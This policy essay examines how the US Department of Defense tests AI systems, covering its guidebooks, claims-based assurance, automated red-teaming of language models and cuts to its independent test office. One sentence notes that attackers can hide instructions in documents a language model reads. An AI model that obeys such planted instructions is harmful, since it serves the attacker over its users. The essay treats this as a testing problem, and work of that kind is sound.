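The Pentagon has no single organisation for testing AI. The Air Force faced a similar problem with aircraft and missiles, and in 1951 it put their testing under one organisation to standardise methods and reduce mishaps, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023).

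The CDAO at first reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, as the proposed team would have. In August 2025 the department moved it down a level, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. One advantage is that the AI office and the developmental testers now share a boss, since the same under secretary sets policy for developmental testing. But the CDAO has probably lost some of its ability to settle disputes with the services. Operational testing remains under DOT&E.

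The CDAO is also short of people. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. CDAO officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department that month. Three people can't examine that many closely, even with the services doing most of the work. The department also hadn't fully defined its AI workforce, and a GAO recommendation that it set a timeline for doing so was still open in September 2025.

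### Guidance on risk

The Department of Defense made more progress on the proposal for a risk-based framework. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, published in February 2025, gives developmental testers detailed advice.

According to the guidebook, a model may fail under conditions scattered through the middle of its normal operating range instead of at the edges. Testers who try a few chosen points and assume smooth behaviour in between, as they do with aircraft, will therefore tend to overestimate how predictable a model is.

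Under the recommended approach, testers join a project while developers are still experimenting and help write testable requirements. They then follow three steps from a NIST framework for managing AI risk: map, measure and manage.

To map the risks, testers identify the mission and what could go wrong in it. They record the developers' choices of model and training data in short standard documents called model cards and data cards. They also work out how the model's scores relate to the mission. For a truck detector, they might estimate how many trucks it can miss before a convoy gets through unnoticed.

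In the measuring step, testers check whether the training data cover the conditions the system will meet, then assess average and worst-case performance separately. Conventional experiments may be good enough for the average, but for the worst case the department recommends a sequential search, in which each result determines the next test. In an invented example, a detector works well in light haze and in heavy haze. Testers following a conventional plan might assume that it also works in moderate haze. A red team would try moderate haze, notice a small drop in performance, vary the angle of the sun, and perhaps find that the detector misses nearly every truck at dusk. Several tools automate such searches, but all need a simulator that the department has accredited.

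A mathematical proof can sometimes show that a trained model's error stays within a limit for every input in a given range. Red-teaming can't show this, because it checks only the inputs that testers try. If a model keeps learning in service, testers have to check its average and worst-case performance again.

Managing the risks means reporting the results so that officials can weigh them against the system's benefits and decide what to fix.

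NIST's three steps organise the work, but they don't determine how much testing a given level of risk requires. The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons come closer to doing so. A panel reviews such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, and the planned tests must establish reliability "sufficient to the potential consequences" of an unintended attack. The later review also covers whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct a fault. A maintenance program doesn't have to meet these requirements, which is roughly what Flournoy meant when she argued against a single approach for everything.

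The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, giving operational testers the specific rules that the general instruction of 2020 lacked. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) recommends runtime assurance, among other methods. In runtime assurance, a simpler system monitors a complex controller and takes over if the controller behaves incorrectly. This is one answer to Llorens's question at the 2020 launch about which failsafes engineers would need to build in.

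The 2025 guidance also covers some of what Chefitz wanted the department to borrow from industry. The February guidebook has a section on simulation and a scheme for analysing AI hazards, which it applies to failures of self-driving cars.

The department has put much of this proposal into written guidance, but applying that guidance will take time and money. Presenters of a webinar on the guidebook warned in their slides, posted by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, that the new approach would change the cost and schedule of tests.

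### Arguing that a system is safe enough

In April 2025 a team from the Pentagon, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory proposed a framework for "claims-based assurance" of military AI (Jin and Kapusta 2025). They wanted the Pentagon to field useful systems quickly without overlooking critical risks or losing the trust of the people involved.

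In claims-based assurance, developers state what they want others to believe about a system, split it into smaller claims, and attach evidence to each. For the truck detector, the main claim might be that an army unit can safely use it for reconnaissance in a certain region. The smaller claims might be that errors stay below 5% in the region's usual weather, that operators notice when images are too poor to use, and that nobody has tampered with the training data.

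This approach lets testers see which tests to redo when circumstances change. If the unit moves somewhere hazier, the evidence for the first claim no longer applies and the evidence for the second may need review, but the check on the training data remains valid. Repeating only the affected tests would reduce the backlog that continuous testing can create.

The method doesn't help with a hazard that nobody wrote down, such as smoke. Developers also have an incentive to write a persuasive case for their own system, so someone independent has to try to refute that case. The paper was only a proposal. The department cleared it for publication, but that doesn't mean it adopted the proposal.

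### General-purpose language models

"Building Trust through Testing" predates the wide use of general-purpose language models. Much of its diagnosis still applies because these models are also brittle, but it is harder to say what a test of them should measure.

A truck detector has one job, and its specification can state an acceptable error rate. People use language models for tasks the developers never trained them to do, sometimes successfully. Testers therefore have to find out which tasks a model is reliable for, as well as how well it does a given task. The Department of Defense made this point in its guidebook, which described the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy". Verification is difficult because there may be no complete specification to check the model against.

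Language models are also harder to score than object detectors. A detector either finds a truck or misses it, but a model's summary of an intelligence report can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the report's most important warning. An expert would have to read both texts to notice the omission, which is slow.

Attackers can now also hide instructions in a document they expect the model to read, so they no longer need to poison the training data or paint a pattern on a tank. A red team has to consider any text the model might receive.

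Outside companies often build these models, and they keep releasing new ones. In its January 2026 AI strategy, which GAO summarised, the department prioritised speed and called for models free of company usage policies that might limit lawful military uses. With fewer restrictions, there will probably be more kinds of use to test, and the strategy's faster timelines leave less time to test them.

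### Tools and red-teaming

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, joined the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in asking companies for a system to test AI models, according to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026). The government wanted to assess new models "as they are released", against benchmarks for particular missions.

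The system would connect to a model, run the tests, score the answers, report the results and then keep monitoring. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that it would include automated red-teaming with hostile prompts and known attack patterns. It would also simulate poor or broken network connections, which matters because a unit can't use a model on a distant server without a working connection.

Of everything on the public record, this most closely matches Flournoy's call for the department and the intelligence agencies to invest in red-teaming. Automation makes it practical to repeat thousands of known attacks on every new model. It is less good at inventing new attacks, so the department would still need human red teams.

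The unit also wanted to know whether people and AI together do better than either alone. The detector and the busy analyst in the earlier truck example would fail this demanding standard.

Tests of teams of people and AI also benefit least from automation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the department wants to test a language model on 20 tasks in 10 conditions each, with 300 trials for every combination, or 60,000 trials in all. A computer might run them in a few days. If each trial needs a person for ten minutes, they take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person, and by then the company will have replaced the model several times. Testers will therefore have to choose a few important tasks for trials with people.

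The call was a request for proposals, so it mainly shows what the department still lacked in March 2026. A Federation of American Scientists policy memo, *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, describes similar gaps. It recommends that the department do more of its own testing instead of relying on vendors or one-off evaluations, and keep testing models after buying them.

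### Money and the general rules

It's unclear whether Congress ever granted the new budgetary authority that the 2020 report recommended for buying test tools and studies. The Defense Innovation Unit's call weakens the case for that authority a little, since the department could evidently ask companies for a large test system under existing rules.

Congress provided $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 so that DOT&E could oversee more of the rapid prototyping and fielding programmes, and later required the Secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, described these measures in a letter of 12 August 2026, released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Neither measure grants the purchasing authority that Flournoy and her co-authors wanted.

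Outside reviewers kept recommending continuous testing. In 2023, the National Academies criticised the Air Force's separation of developmental and operational testing. The Defense Science Board (2024), a committee that advises the Pentagon, went further in August 2024. It called for the department to move beyond a test system built around buying decisions and to continue testing during training and operations. This makes sense for machine learning, because a unit exercising in bad weather could produce test data on the latest retrained model that would otherwise require a special trial.

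The department's general policies were slow to change. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, a December 2025 audit, made 13 recommendations to the Secretary and the services. It called on them to involve testers in planning how to buy a weapon, get continuing feedback from users, and test repeatedly with tools such as digital twins, computer models that engineers keep matched to a real system. The department agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one, according to GAO's summary. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the rejected recommendation was addressed to the Navy.

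Eight months later, the department and the services had not addressed any of the 13, according to Warren and Norcross. This doesn't prove bad faith, since Pentagon-wide rules take time to rewrite, but it means the AI guidebooks build on general policies that GAO still considered out of date.

### The cuts to DOT&E

The clearest reversal came on 27 May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff cuts at DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law didn't require, and that these slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

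The order left 30 civilian posts and up to 15 military ones. Sources disagree about how many there were before. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff. A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts, but Warren and Norcross cite the same audit for a figure of 126. The higher figure fits Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), which reports that Hegseth cut nearly 100. Some of the difference may come from vacancies and from whether a count includes administrative staff.

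GAO's table also shows that authorised civilian posts had partly recovered, to 45, by January 2026. DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. As a rough measure of workload, there were about three programmes per post before the order, nearly six just after it, and just under four in January 2026.

These averages don't measure expertise. According to the highlights page of GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar kinds of warfare, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. But GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

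Former senior defence officials partly agreed with Hegseth. They told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*) that the cuts could get weapons into service faster but risked losing critical independent oversight. This repeats the "bottleneck" argument from the 2020 launch, though Hegseth responded by reducing oversight, whereas Flournoy and her co-authors had wanted to make testing more efficient.

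GAO's figures cover all weapons, so they don't show how much oversight of AI the department lost. AI projects may well be among the most likely to lose oversight, because many suit the faster purchasing routes. DOT&E had only 15 of roughly 110 rapid prototyping and fielding efforts on its oversight list in February 2026, and its staff feared that the services might use that route to avoid some tests. Douglas Schmidt, then the director, approved the manual on operational testing of AI less than six months before Hegseth's order, so the office lost much of its staff just as it needed people to apply the new procedures.

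In July 2026 DOT&E also removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website. According to POGO, a watchdog group that campaigns against the cuts, DOT&E's parent department described this as a measure to strengthen operational security. That reason is hard to accept because the reports were unclassified and had been public for years. The files were still on the site in mid-August for anyone who had the addresses. Warren and Norcross demanded that Hegseth restore the reports (Terrill 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*), and POGO posted links to the old ones, but those don't include new test results. Unless DOT&E resumes publication, officers and outside researchers will find it harder to learn how the next AI systems performed in operational testing.
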